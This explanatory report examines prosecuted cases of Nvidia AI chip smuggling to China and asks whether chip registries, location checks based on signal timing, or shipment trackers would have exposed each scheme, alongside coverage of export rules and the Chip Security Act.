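# What chip tracking would have revealed in prosecuted AI chip smuggling cases

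## What is AI chip diversion, and how does it happen?

AI chip diversion means sending an export-controlled AI chip to a place or user other than the one the seller declared and the government permitted. Most of the prosecuted cases involve chips from Nvidia, the dominant American maker of AI chips. Most of the alleged routes end in China, where the United States has restricted exports of such chips since October 2022. By December 2026, prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan had brought charges.

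Front companies and transshipment recur in these cases. A front company poses as the buyer or user to hide the real one. Transshipment is the routing of goods through a third country on the way to their real destination. Researchers have proposed several ways of tracking chips to make both harder: a registry of who owns each chip and where it should be, a location check on the chip while it is running, or a tracking device in the shipment. How much any of these would add depends on what existing records already show and who can see them.

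### From the chip to the data centre

The chips in these cases are graphics processing units (GPUs). *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a Commerce Department agent's sworn statement in a Houston case, describes a GPU as a circuit for very fast calculation, which developers need to process the data behind an AI system. GPUs contain tensor cores, which speed up operations on matrices (grids of numbers). These operations make up most of the computation in training and running AI models. The prosecutions involve Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200, and the newer B200 and B300.

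Large AI systems need many GPUs working together, so Nvidia also sells them mounted on a baseboard, a platform that joins several into one unit. The HGX A100 baseboard carries eight 80 GB GPUs, and the 640 GB in its product name is their combined memory. A server builder then fits the baseboard into a server with the central processors that run the operating system. Fox lists loose GPUs, baseboards and finished servers as controlled goods, under three different classification codes. The parts therefore remain controlled when a server is taken apart, but they are harder to track, because a technician can lift a baseboard out of its server and anyone can peel a serial-number sticker off a box.

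Nvidia's chips may be sold once or several times before they reach a data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three sales channels. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. The rest buy through distributors, which usually sell to resellers rather than to the final customer. There are only a few big distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but there are many resellers around the world, most of them small.

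Legal responsibility weakens along this chain. Nvidia and the server builders are not legally responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert them. A warning sign in a transaction does create a duty to ask questions, and an exporter may not protect itself by avoiding the answers. Foreign resellers are also liable under American law, but checking what a foreign company did with its purchases requires access to its records and possibly a visit, which Avellar and Grunewald think may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments.

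### Which exports needed a licence

An American exporter works out whether it needs a licence based on the item's classification, the destination country, who will use it, and what for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decides on licence applications.

The controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022, when BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips, and computers containing them, bound for China, including Hong Kong and Macau. BIS said it aimed to keep advanced computing out of China's military modernisation, intelligence gathering and surveillance. Fox gives the threshold as a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 combined with a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Total processing performance is a chip's arithmetic speed, weighted by the precision of the numbers it handles. Performance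 density is that score divided by the chip's area, and including it stops buyers from getting round the limit by combining many small, dense chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a second round of export controls on 17 October 2023, and they took effect a month later. They covered chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market after the 2022 rule. As the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities*, they also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to other countries that BIS regarded as security or diversion risks.

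Exports to the main transit points in the prosecuted cases generally did not need a licence. Fox notes this for Taiwan and Thailand, and EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Los Angeles said the same of Malaysia and Singapore. But a licence was required if the customer had its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, even when the customer itself was elsewhere. Sending the goods onward to China also required a licence, and an exporter who knew of a plan to do so without one was breaking the law from the start.

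Exporting an H100 server to a Malaysian company could be lawful if the server was for use in Malaysia, but unlawful if the same company was going to forward it to China. The invoice could be identical in both cases, and a truthful-looking form at an American port would not show the plan to forward the server or its later shipment to China.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, seemed likely to close this gap with a worldwide licence requirement, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its withdrawal that May and never enforced it. The Trump administration partly closed the gap with a new rule on 16 November 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,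 Thailand or Brazil, where the agency sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting other officials.

The same rule also covers getting computing power without smuggling chips. Exporters now need a licence when they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence.

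Policy on the H200 has moved in the opposite direction. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the chip to approved customers in China. According to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for a narrow range of older AI hardware on 13 January 2026. The conditions include customer screening, independent testing in the United States, and evidence that the sales will not leave American buyers short. The next day the president imposed a 25 percent tariff on the same chips, due when they enter the United States on their way abroad.

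None of this made the earlier shipments lawful. Exporters still need a licence to send H200s to China, and American investigators say the defendants in the Houston and New York cases had none. Awkwardly, the Justice Department announced the Houston smuggling case, which includes H200s, on the same day as the president's announcement.

### Seven steps and the records they leave

A chip going from an honest supplier to a hidden buyer in China can pass through seven steps: order, customer vetting, export declaration, transport, arrival and storage, inspection, and switch-on in China. Some schemes skip steps or change their order. Prosecutors in New York allege that the real servers had already left for China when inspectors came, and in the Houston case the GPUs were stored in American warehouses before they were exported.

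The order produces a purchase order and an invoice, which the buyer and seller keep, and a payment, which their banks see. Nvidia has a record of the order only if it made the sale. A sale between two American companies is not an export, so a firm in Florida or Texas can buy controlled GPUs without filing anything with BIS. The payment may reveal more than the paperwork. According to Morrison Foerster, about $1 million in the Los Angeles case came from a company in China rather than from any of the listed end users. A bank could have seen the source of that money, but it would have needed the shipping papers to notice the mismatch.

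The seller is responsible for vetting customers. Its compliance department asks the buyer who will use the chips, where and for what, and keeps a signed end-use statement along with whatever it finds about the buyer's business. Morrison Foerster advises suppliers to check physical signs as well, such as whether a supposed data centre has the power, cooling and floor space for the hardware it has ordered. If the export needs a licence, BIS receives the buyer's name and the quantities before the chips ship. If it doesn't, the seller keeps the records unless BIS asks for them. BIS has the authority to ask, but Avellar and Grunewald say it is unclear how systematically it does so. The November 2026 rule makes the largest difference at this stage, because a Malaysian or Singaporean buyer without an American parent now needs approval from a government reviewer as well as from a sales team that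 has an interest in approving the sale.

At the border, the exporter or its freight forwarder files an export declaration, known as Electronic Export Information, through a government system called the Automated Export System. According to Fox, this is required for goods worth $2,500 or more, and for goods of any value that need a licence. BIS, Customs and Border Protection and the Census Bureau can consult the filings, which are not public. This is the only one of the seven steps that routinely gives the American government a record of an unlicensed shipment. But the exporter writes the declaration and can falsify it. In Houston, according to Fox, the conspirators declared GPUs as "adapters" and "contactor controllers". The Los Angeles defendants allegedly used the code for low-technology goods and named freight forwarders as the final recipients. The declaration also covers only the departure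 from the United States. If someone in Malaysia later sends the crate on to Hong Kong, other governments hold any customs records of that shipment.

Transport produces an air waybill for air freight or a bill of lading for sea freight, along with tracking entries in the carrier's system. The shipper, the carrier and the recipient can see these records. The records follow a container or package, and the carrier relies largely on the shipper for information about the contents. In the Houston case, the orders sent to the logistics company typically gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets. BIS could compare carriers' data with export declarations after the fact. Avellar and Grunewald recommend doing this for a random sample of chips, but they expect such checks to catch only smugglers of low to moderate sophistication, because documents can be forged.

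Chips are less well documented after they arrive. A warehouse or data centre normally has a receiving report and an inventory log, which show that a shipment came in and whether the quantity was right. These records belong to the operator, and American record-keeping rules do not currently cover inventory logs, except for a class of pre-approved foreign data centres that must keep them and report to BIS twice a year. For all other operators, BIS has a running total of what exporters said they shipped, and it cannot tell from that total whether the servers are still in the building.

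The sixth step is a physical inspection, either an end-use check, in which officials visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer declared and in use as declared, or an audit by the supplier. In both cases, the inspectors collect a count, serial numbers and photographs, and report to whoever sent them. The company in the Los Angeles case failed an end-use check in Singapore. But inspections are expensive, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports, given BIS's relatively small budget and outdated technology. Inspectors also need a reliable list of what should be there, and they need to check that the machines work. In the New York case, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with real-looking labels.

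The last step, when an engineer in China powers up a diverted server, matters most to the policy, but no American agency or supplier routinely gets a record of it. The logs stay with the data centre's operator. Avellar and Grunewald describe how a chip could give evidence of its location at this point by answering timed messages from servers at known places. They class the method as novel, meaning that nobody yet uses it to verify compliance with export controls.

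### The cases and their legal status

Nearly everything publicly known about these schemes comes from prosecutors and investigators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which announced the New York charges, states that an indictment is an accusation and that the defendants are presumed innocent. One of the three defendants, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, entering his plea on 8 October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

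That case also has the most recent developments. Prosecutors filed the original indictment under seal on 17 March 2026 and unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). On 8 December they added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

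The Singapore charges are instead for fraud by false representation and money laundering, and a conviction would not require proof that a chip reached China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips case* (2026) reports the July charges against four companies and the seizure of assets worth 56 million Singapore dollars. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), published four months later, covers a fifth individual, Shi Bingzhe, whose two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers in 41 transactions.

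The sums in the table measure different things, so they can't be added together. The New York figure of $2.5 billion is everything the alleged front company bought, the Houston figure combines completed and attempted exports, and the Tampa and Los Angeles figures are payments from China. Case statuses dated January 2026 may well be out of date. By 1 December, EconoTimes had counted 14 defendants in five American prosecutions, with guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

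| Case and court | Date of charges | Goods | Alleged value | Alleged route | Legal status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro: *U.S. v. Liaw*, 26 Cr. 100, Southern District of New York | March 2026; new indictment unsealed 8 December 2026 | Servers with Nvidia GPUs | About $2.5 billion bought, of which at least $510 million diverted in April and May 2025 | United States, Taiwan, elsewhere in Southeast Asia, China | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large; Shao charged | U.S. Department of Justice; AsiaOne; EconoTimes |
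| Houston: *U.S. v. Hsu*, 4:25-cr-510, *U.S. v. Yuan*, 4:25-mj-712, and *U.S. v. Gong*, 4:25-mj-718, Southern District of Texas | Hsu 2025; Yuan 28 November 2025; Gong 2 December 2025 | A100, H100 and H200 GPUs; baseboards | At least $160 million, including attempts | U.S. warehouses to China and Hong Kong, partly through Singapore and Malaysia | Hsu pleaded guilty; Yuan and Gong charged (January 2026) | Fox; Morrison Foerster |
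| Tampa: *U.S. v. Ho*, 8:25-cr-530, Middle District of Florida | 13 November 2025 | Nvidia GPUs | Nearly $4 million in transfers from China | United States to China through intermediaries; contracts named users in Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged (January 2026) | Morrison Foerster |
| Los Angeles: *U.S. v. Geng*, 2:25-mj-4821, Central District of California | 1 August 2025 | AI chips | About $1 million from one company in China, plus other payments | United States to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia | Two people charged (January 2026) | Morrison Foerster |
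| Singapore: State Courts | February 2025 to November 2026 | Servers that may contain Nvidia chips, 917 of them in the latest charges | S$56 million in assets seized | Singapore to Malaysia, possibly onward | Five people and six companies charged | AsiaOne; AsiaOne |
| Taiwan: Keelung District Prosecutors Office | 24 August 2026 | 130 B300 servers | – | 74 of the servers into China | Nine people charged | EconoTimes |

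## What would a registry or a location check have reported?

The records described so far cover orders, crates and declarations, but none tracks an individual chip. A chip registry, a location check and a shipment tracker would each provide some of that missing information. They use different data from different people, and each would provide no information at some of the seven steps.

### The chip registry

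*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that a chip registry might list each chip's unique identifier (such as a serial number), the company that bought it, and the site or country where it is deployed. Nvidia could enter the identifier at the factory. After that, every server builder, distributor and reseller would have to record its buyer, and the final owner would have to record the chip's site and update it after any move.

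A registry needs to identify each GPU, not just each server. If it listed only servers, a smuggler could leave the empty chassis at the declared address and send its eight GPUs elsewhere, and every entry would still look correct.

A registry would mainly let people compare records. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 800 GPUs from one distributor and 800 from another, and gives both the same small data centre as the site. Each distributor knows only about its own sale and may find it plausible. Someone with access to the registry would see 1,600 GPUs at one address and could ask whether the building has enough power for them. A registry is therefore most useful when orders are placed and customers are vetted. BIS could also use it to check export declarations, by comparing a company's filings with the controlled chips it is known to own.

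But a registry contains only what people report to it. If a front company registers its chips under its own name at a false address and never contradicts itself, the registry will contain no mismatch. If chips leave the United States in a crate with a false description, the registry will still list them at the American address during transport. After they arrive, it will add only what the owner chooses to enter.

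The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points to a similar system for mobile phones. Each phone transmits a unique number when it joins a network, and the operator can refuse phones reported stolen. This works because a phone is of little use without a network. A diverted GPU, however, can run in a private data centre with no outside connection, so it never has to identify itself.

Avellar and Grunewald propose checking the registry's entries by physical inspection. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check them and send them back. BIS would treat a missed deadline as a warning sign. They suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

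If BIS chose chips at random, a few requests could reveal that many were missing. If a fraction *f* of an owner's chips is missing and BIS asks to see *n* of the owner's chips, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With half the chips missing, four requests give a 94 percent chance. With a tenth missing, it takes 22 requests to reach 90 percent. Keeping a few real chips to show BIS would not help the owner much, because the owner would not know which ones BIS would request. Staff would still have to watch for swapped identifiers and replicas.

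### The location check

A location check measures a chip's location instead of relying on the owner's statement. It works because a chip can prove its identity and no signal travels faster than light.

The proof of identity is attestation. Each chip contains its own secret cryptographic key, and the manufacturer keeps a matching public key, which can verify the chip's signatures but cannot produce them. A check then goes as follows:

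1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark server stops the clock and verifies the signature with the public key.
4. The server's operator converts the time into a maximum distance and compares it with the chip's declared site.

Nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is random, and no other computer can reply for the chip because only the chip has the key. A smuggler could put a relay in Singapore and the chip in Guangzhou, but the relay would have to forward the number to Guangzhou and wait for the signature, which would add to the measured response time.

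The maximum distance is:

distance ≤ speed × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

The speed is the speed of the signal, and the processing time is how long the chip takes to produce its signature. The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back.

Light in ordinary optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip replies to a landmark server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, and we ignore processing time for now, the chip is at most 200 × 5 / 2 = 500 km away. It cannot be in Guangzhou, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 2 × 2,600 / 200 = 26 milliseconds.

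Microwave links and hollow-core fibre carry signals faster than ordinary fibre does, at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 300 km per millisecond. At that speed the 5-millisecond reply puts the chip within 750 km, which still rules out Guangzhou, because a reply from there needs at least 17.3 milliseconds. A 20-millisecond reply would rule out Guangzhou at fibre speed, where the limit is 2,000 km, but not at vacuum speed, where it is 3,000 km.

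The Chinese island of Hainan is closer to Singapore than Guangzhou is. It is roughly 2,000 km away, so a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum could make the round trip in about 13 milliseconds. A landmark server in Singapore would need a faster reply than that to rule out Hainan and the mainland. The margin is much smaller in Taipei, which is about 250 km from the Chinese city of Fuzhou. A chip in Taipei would have to reply to a local landmark server in under 1.7 milliseconds to rule out Fuzhou.

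The distance limit also depends on how much processing time the operator subtracts. Subtracting 1 millisecond from the 5 lowers the limit from 500 km to 400 km. But if the chip took only 0.2 milliseconds to sign, it could be as far as 480 km away, outside the calculated circle. The safe choice is to subtract nothing, or only the shortest time in which the chip could possibly sign, and accept a larger circle.

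The result is too coarse to distinguish some neighbouring countries. A circle of 500 km around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and all of the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor, so a chip declared in Singapore but running in Johor would pass. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy puts the precision of these methods at between 10 and 1,000 km, against 3 to 100 m for GPS in most cases. It still prefers timing to GPS, because someone can fake a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment, and satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre. According to the institute, finding a chip anywhere in the world has several unsolved problems. Export enforcement mostly needs to show only that a chip is outside a restricted country, and the institute recommends adding that capability to chips as soon as possible.

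A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one proves almost nothing, because congestion, a roundabout route or a deliberate delay can all lengthen the trip. A slow reply to a landmark server in Singapore therefore can't show that a chip is in China. A fast reply to one in Hong Kong might, but a smuggler has no reason to let the chip send it.

In a smuggling case, the most likely result of a location check is that a chip that should be reporting its location is not. Other possible results, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, are that a chip stops reporting, its apparent location makes no sense, or its reply time suddenly changes. A sudden change in reply time could mean that someone moved the chip or that the data centre changed its internet connection.

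Location checks have several known weaknesses. An owner can delay replies to blur a chip's location, or use a faster line than the operator expects to make the chip look closer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy mentions dark fibre, which is spare cable without the congestion and detours of the public internet. This would deceive an operator who had calibrated the check to ordinary traffic, but not one who used the physical limit on signal speed. Calibrating to ordinary traffic gives a smaller circle of possible locations but makes the check less secure. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that someone who gains control of a landmark server can falsify the timings. A stolen key would defeat attestation. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a registry and a dense network of landmark servers near high-risk countries. The institute thinks that with a registry, faking locations on a large scale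 would probably be impractical for most adversaries other than states.

A location check doesn't work while a chip is in a crate, because the chip needs power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald accept that it could not detect diversion in transit. At the order and vetting stages, it provides no information about a new customer, but it might provide a good deal about a returning one. For example, a seller has reason to hold an order for another hundred servers if the buyer's first hundred have never reported their location.

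### The shipment tracker

A shipment tracker fills part of the gap in transport. It is a separate device with its own battery, placed in the packaging or inside a server, that reports its position, normally over a mobile network. An investigator, exporter or carrier has to install it, and whoever does receives the location data without relying on the buyer.

In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to reach China. Other people in the supply chain said they knew of trackers in servers from Dell and Super Micro, usually hidden in the packaging. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. Traders had learned to look for them. Reuters did not establish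 how many shipments carried trackers, or how often one led to an arrest.

The main limitation of a tracker is that it reports its own location, which may not be where the servers are. If someone repacks the servers in a Malaysian warehouse and leaves the old boxes behind with the tracker in them, the track ends at the warehouse, as it would for an honest delivery. A tracker inside the server is harder to find, but it may lose its signal among metal racks or run out of battery. Investigators also need a reason to choose a shipment before it leaves, so covert trackers are better at confirming a suspicion than raising one. Routine tracking by exporters would remove that problem, but the buyer would know about it.

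The table assumes that the chips are enrolled and the devices work.

| Step | Chip registry | Location check | Shipment tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The buyer's holdings across all sellers | Nothing on a first order | Nothing |
| Customer vetting | Sites and quantities the buyer has declared before | Whether the buyer's earlier chips still report | Where the buyer's earlier tracked shipments went |
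| Export declaration | Controlled chips the exporter owns, to compare with its filing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Transport | Nothing | Nothing | Route and stops |
| Arrival and storage | Whatever the owner enters | Nothing, until silence becomes a flag | Delivery address, and onward movement if the device stays with the goods |
| Inspection | A list of the chips that should be there | Proof that a running machine contains those chips | Usually nothing |
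| Switch-on in China | Nothing by itself | A missing or failed reply | Usually nothing |

### What already works, and what it costs

Researchers have made a rudimentary version of the timing method work on Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. This version is reportedly due first on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300.

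In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers could choose to install. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free managed service, also available as an open-source project, that shows customers where their GPUs are, monitors the machines' health and checks the GPUs' integrity cryptographically. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether this could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

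On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it will require Fleet Intelligence software for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPU computing) outside the United States. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia says it will also continue to visit customers after delivery to check that products are where they should be.

This is a real change, since a neocloud that never connects its GPUs will now be breaking a supplier's condition. But it is narrower than the location check described above. A trading company that poses as the final user may not count as a neocloud, and a reseller that never installs the servers has nothing to connect. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. An honest customer could use it to show that its chips are in place, but a dishonest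 customer would learn that chips were missing before Nvidia or BIS did. To catch that customer, Nvidia or BIS would have to notice the missing reports without waiting for the customer to produce them.

Some buyers may install the tool voluntarily. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt it if that helped its customers get approved for GPUs. Exports to Malaysia have generally needed a licence since the November 2026 rule, so buyers there now have a reason to volunteer.

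Cost does not look like the main obstacle. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The estimates may differ because they assume different networks. Even $12.5 million a year is only half a percent of the $2.5 billion that the alleged front company in the New York case spent on servers. Neither estimate includes the work of following up on flags, which could easily cost more than the landmark servers.

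### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). As first described, it would have required chipmakers such as Nvidia to include location-verification technology before exporting their chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 26 March 2026, according to its release *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, an announcement from the office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsored the bill in the House.

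The version of the Chip Security Act that passed the committee is less strict than its reputation suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text, which requires exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, reads these measures as alternatives from which the Commerce Department would choose. Newsroom America likewise lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as options. A company attestation here is a company's assurance about its chips, not a cryptographic proof produced by the chip. The Act could therefore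 become law and take full effect without any chip responding to a landmark server.

By November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a slate of such measures for the first time. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that implementing the act would cost the federal government about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress appropriates the money. That is a modest sum for monitoring a worldwide trade, which suggests that companies would do most of the checking.

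The chip industry's main objection is feasibility. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, opposed blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" on-chip mechanisms. He argued that rushing to legislate costly and unproven features could undermine trust in American chips around the world.

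Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed chips and co-sponsors the Act, has disputed this from the start. In 2025 he told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that they could implement the measures, and summed up their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put it in writing, and Newsroom America reported that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

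Foster's recollection alone would be weak evidence, but it fits what Nvidia has done since. Nvidia is about to make customers verify the location of their GPUs, so it can't easily claim that verification is impossible. A better objection is that verification is untested. A prototype and a monitoring tool for cooperative customers do not show how well the method would work against people trying to defeat it, or in data centres that have no internet connection for security reasons. The office of Sen. Cotton, the Act's Senate sponsor, conceded in a March 2026 letter that "no tool is foolproof", though it argued for location verification on the basis of past concealment methods.

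Six companies that specialise in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology have also backed the Act, according to an NBC News report relayed in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They argue that it would close loopholes and make American chip companies more competitive. They know the problem well but may also gain business from a tracking requirement.

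Control over the chips is a separate dispute. Nvidia has said that it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal by the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund based on the 2025 text, replies that the Act may not be read as requiring them. A location check doesn't need a kill switch. But the distinction may not last, because Foster plans a stricter bill for the new year under which an advanced GPU would need a verified licence before it could connect. That would directly address chips that don't report, since not reporting would then have consequences for the user. It would also give someone other than the owner a say in whether the chip works, which is close to what Nvidia objects to.

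### Rules for testing past cases

None of these systems was compulsory when the chips in the prosecuted cases moved, so asking what they would have reported requires some assumptions.

The first assumption is that Nvidia had entered every controlled GPU in a registry before its first sale, and that every later seller and owner had a duty to update it. This duty would cover sales between two American companies, although they are not exports. The assumption is generous, because Avellar and Grunewald doubt that a registry could cover re-exports from every country without help from foreign governments. Any result that depends on a foreign reseller's honesty is weak.

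This section counts the H100, H200, B200 and B300 as chips that could have taken part in a location check. The prototype ran on an H100, the H200 belongs to the same generation, and Nvidia's own system is meant for the generation of the B200 and B300. The older A100 counts for the registry only, because Nvidia introduced the relevant form of attestation with the H100 and this section does not assume that an earlier chip could do the same. A second generous assumption is that the check was ready in time, even though Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence only after most of the alleged shipments.

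The grace period is the time allowed after delivery before a silent chip counts as a flag. The default is 60 days, which is a working assumption rather than a figure from law. For chips that never arrive at the declared site, the 60 days run from the expected delivery date. Honest buyers need time to install racks, power, cooling and network connections, and a one-week deadline would flag many of them. But a longer grace period lets a fast scheme take in more servers before the first flag. If a buyer receives 50 servers a week from 1 April, the first flag comes on 31 May, after the buyer has received nine batches, or 450 servers. With a 14-day grace period, it would come on 15 April, after the buyer had received 150.

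The grace period applies only when a chip fails to respond. A chip is flagged immediately if it has two registered owners or responds from a location inconsistent with its registry entry.

It is harder to decide what to assume about the defendants' behaviour, because people who knew about a location check would have planned around it, as traders did with shipment trackers. The simplest test is to work out what the systems would have reported if everyone had acted as prosecutors allege. But a flag that someone could easily have avoided is less useful than one they could have avoided only by, say, keeping thousands of genuine GPUs running in Malaysia. In the second case the system would succeed even without raising a flag, because the GPUs would stay in Malaysia.

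Finally, a flag, meaning a mismatch or missing report, only gives an investigator a reason to look, and many flags will have innocent explanations. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, the roughly 100,000 GPUs under Fleet Intelligence would need about 450 replacements a year, and each could look like a chip that had stopped reporting. An investigator could easily tell a single failed GPU from a whole delivery that never came online, but would have to check both.

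Whoever receives a flag may not be able to act on it. A flag that reaches only the buyer is useless if the buyer is the smuggler. A supplier that receives one can stop the next delivery within a day, if it is willing to lose the sale. BIS can open an investigation and compare the flag with export filings, but this may take weeks or months, and by then the servers may already be running in China. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think that even this would not close the agency's resource gap. The date of a flag is therefore the earliest date someone could have acted on it, and the scheme could have continued after that.

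## Would tracking have exposed the dummy servers in the Super Micro case?

In the New York case, *United States v. Liaw*, prosecutors allege that the defendants staged non-working replicas of Nvidia-based servers for inspectors in Southeast Asian warehouses, when the real machines had already gone to China. A replica would fail a location check because it can't sign a random number with a GPU's secret key. But the buyer's cover story was that the servers were in storage, and a genuine server in a box doesn't respond either. Exposing the scheme would have required someone to stop accepting the lack of response and ask for a better test than a visual inspection.

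### How the servers allegedly reached China

The original indictment of March 2026 charged three people. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and was its senior vice president of business development and a board member. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant, and prosecutors refer to it only as "the U.S. Manufacturer". Super Micro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed on the day of the arrests that the case concerned three people associated with the company.

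According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly directed executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The shipments to China needed a licence, and neither the defendants nor Super Micro had one.

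Prosecutors did not name Company-1 in the March indictment. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that it was OBON Corp, a Bangkok company, and that some of its servers allegedly went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba (The Star, *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, 2026). American authorities had not publicly accused either company at that point. Alibaba told Reuters that it had no business relationship with Super Micro or OBON and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres (Quartz, 2026).

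Company-1's orders grew quickly. It was Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal year 2024, bringing in $99.7 million of revenue, according to the indictment cited in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026). Over 2024 and 2025 together, it bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers.

Some of the hurry came from America's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licence requirements to Southeast Asia from 13 May 2025. That January, Liaw allegedly texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A few days later he promised to ship "all your 512 x B200" by February. In March the executive sent him a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and admitted to being "very concerned". Liaw allegedly offered reassurance and kept asking about orders.

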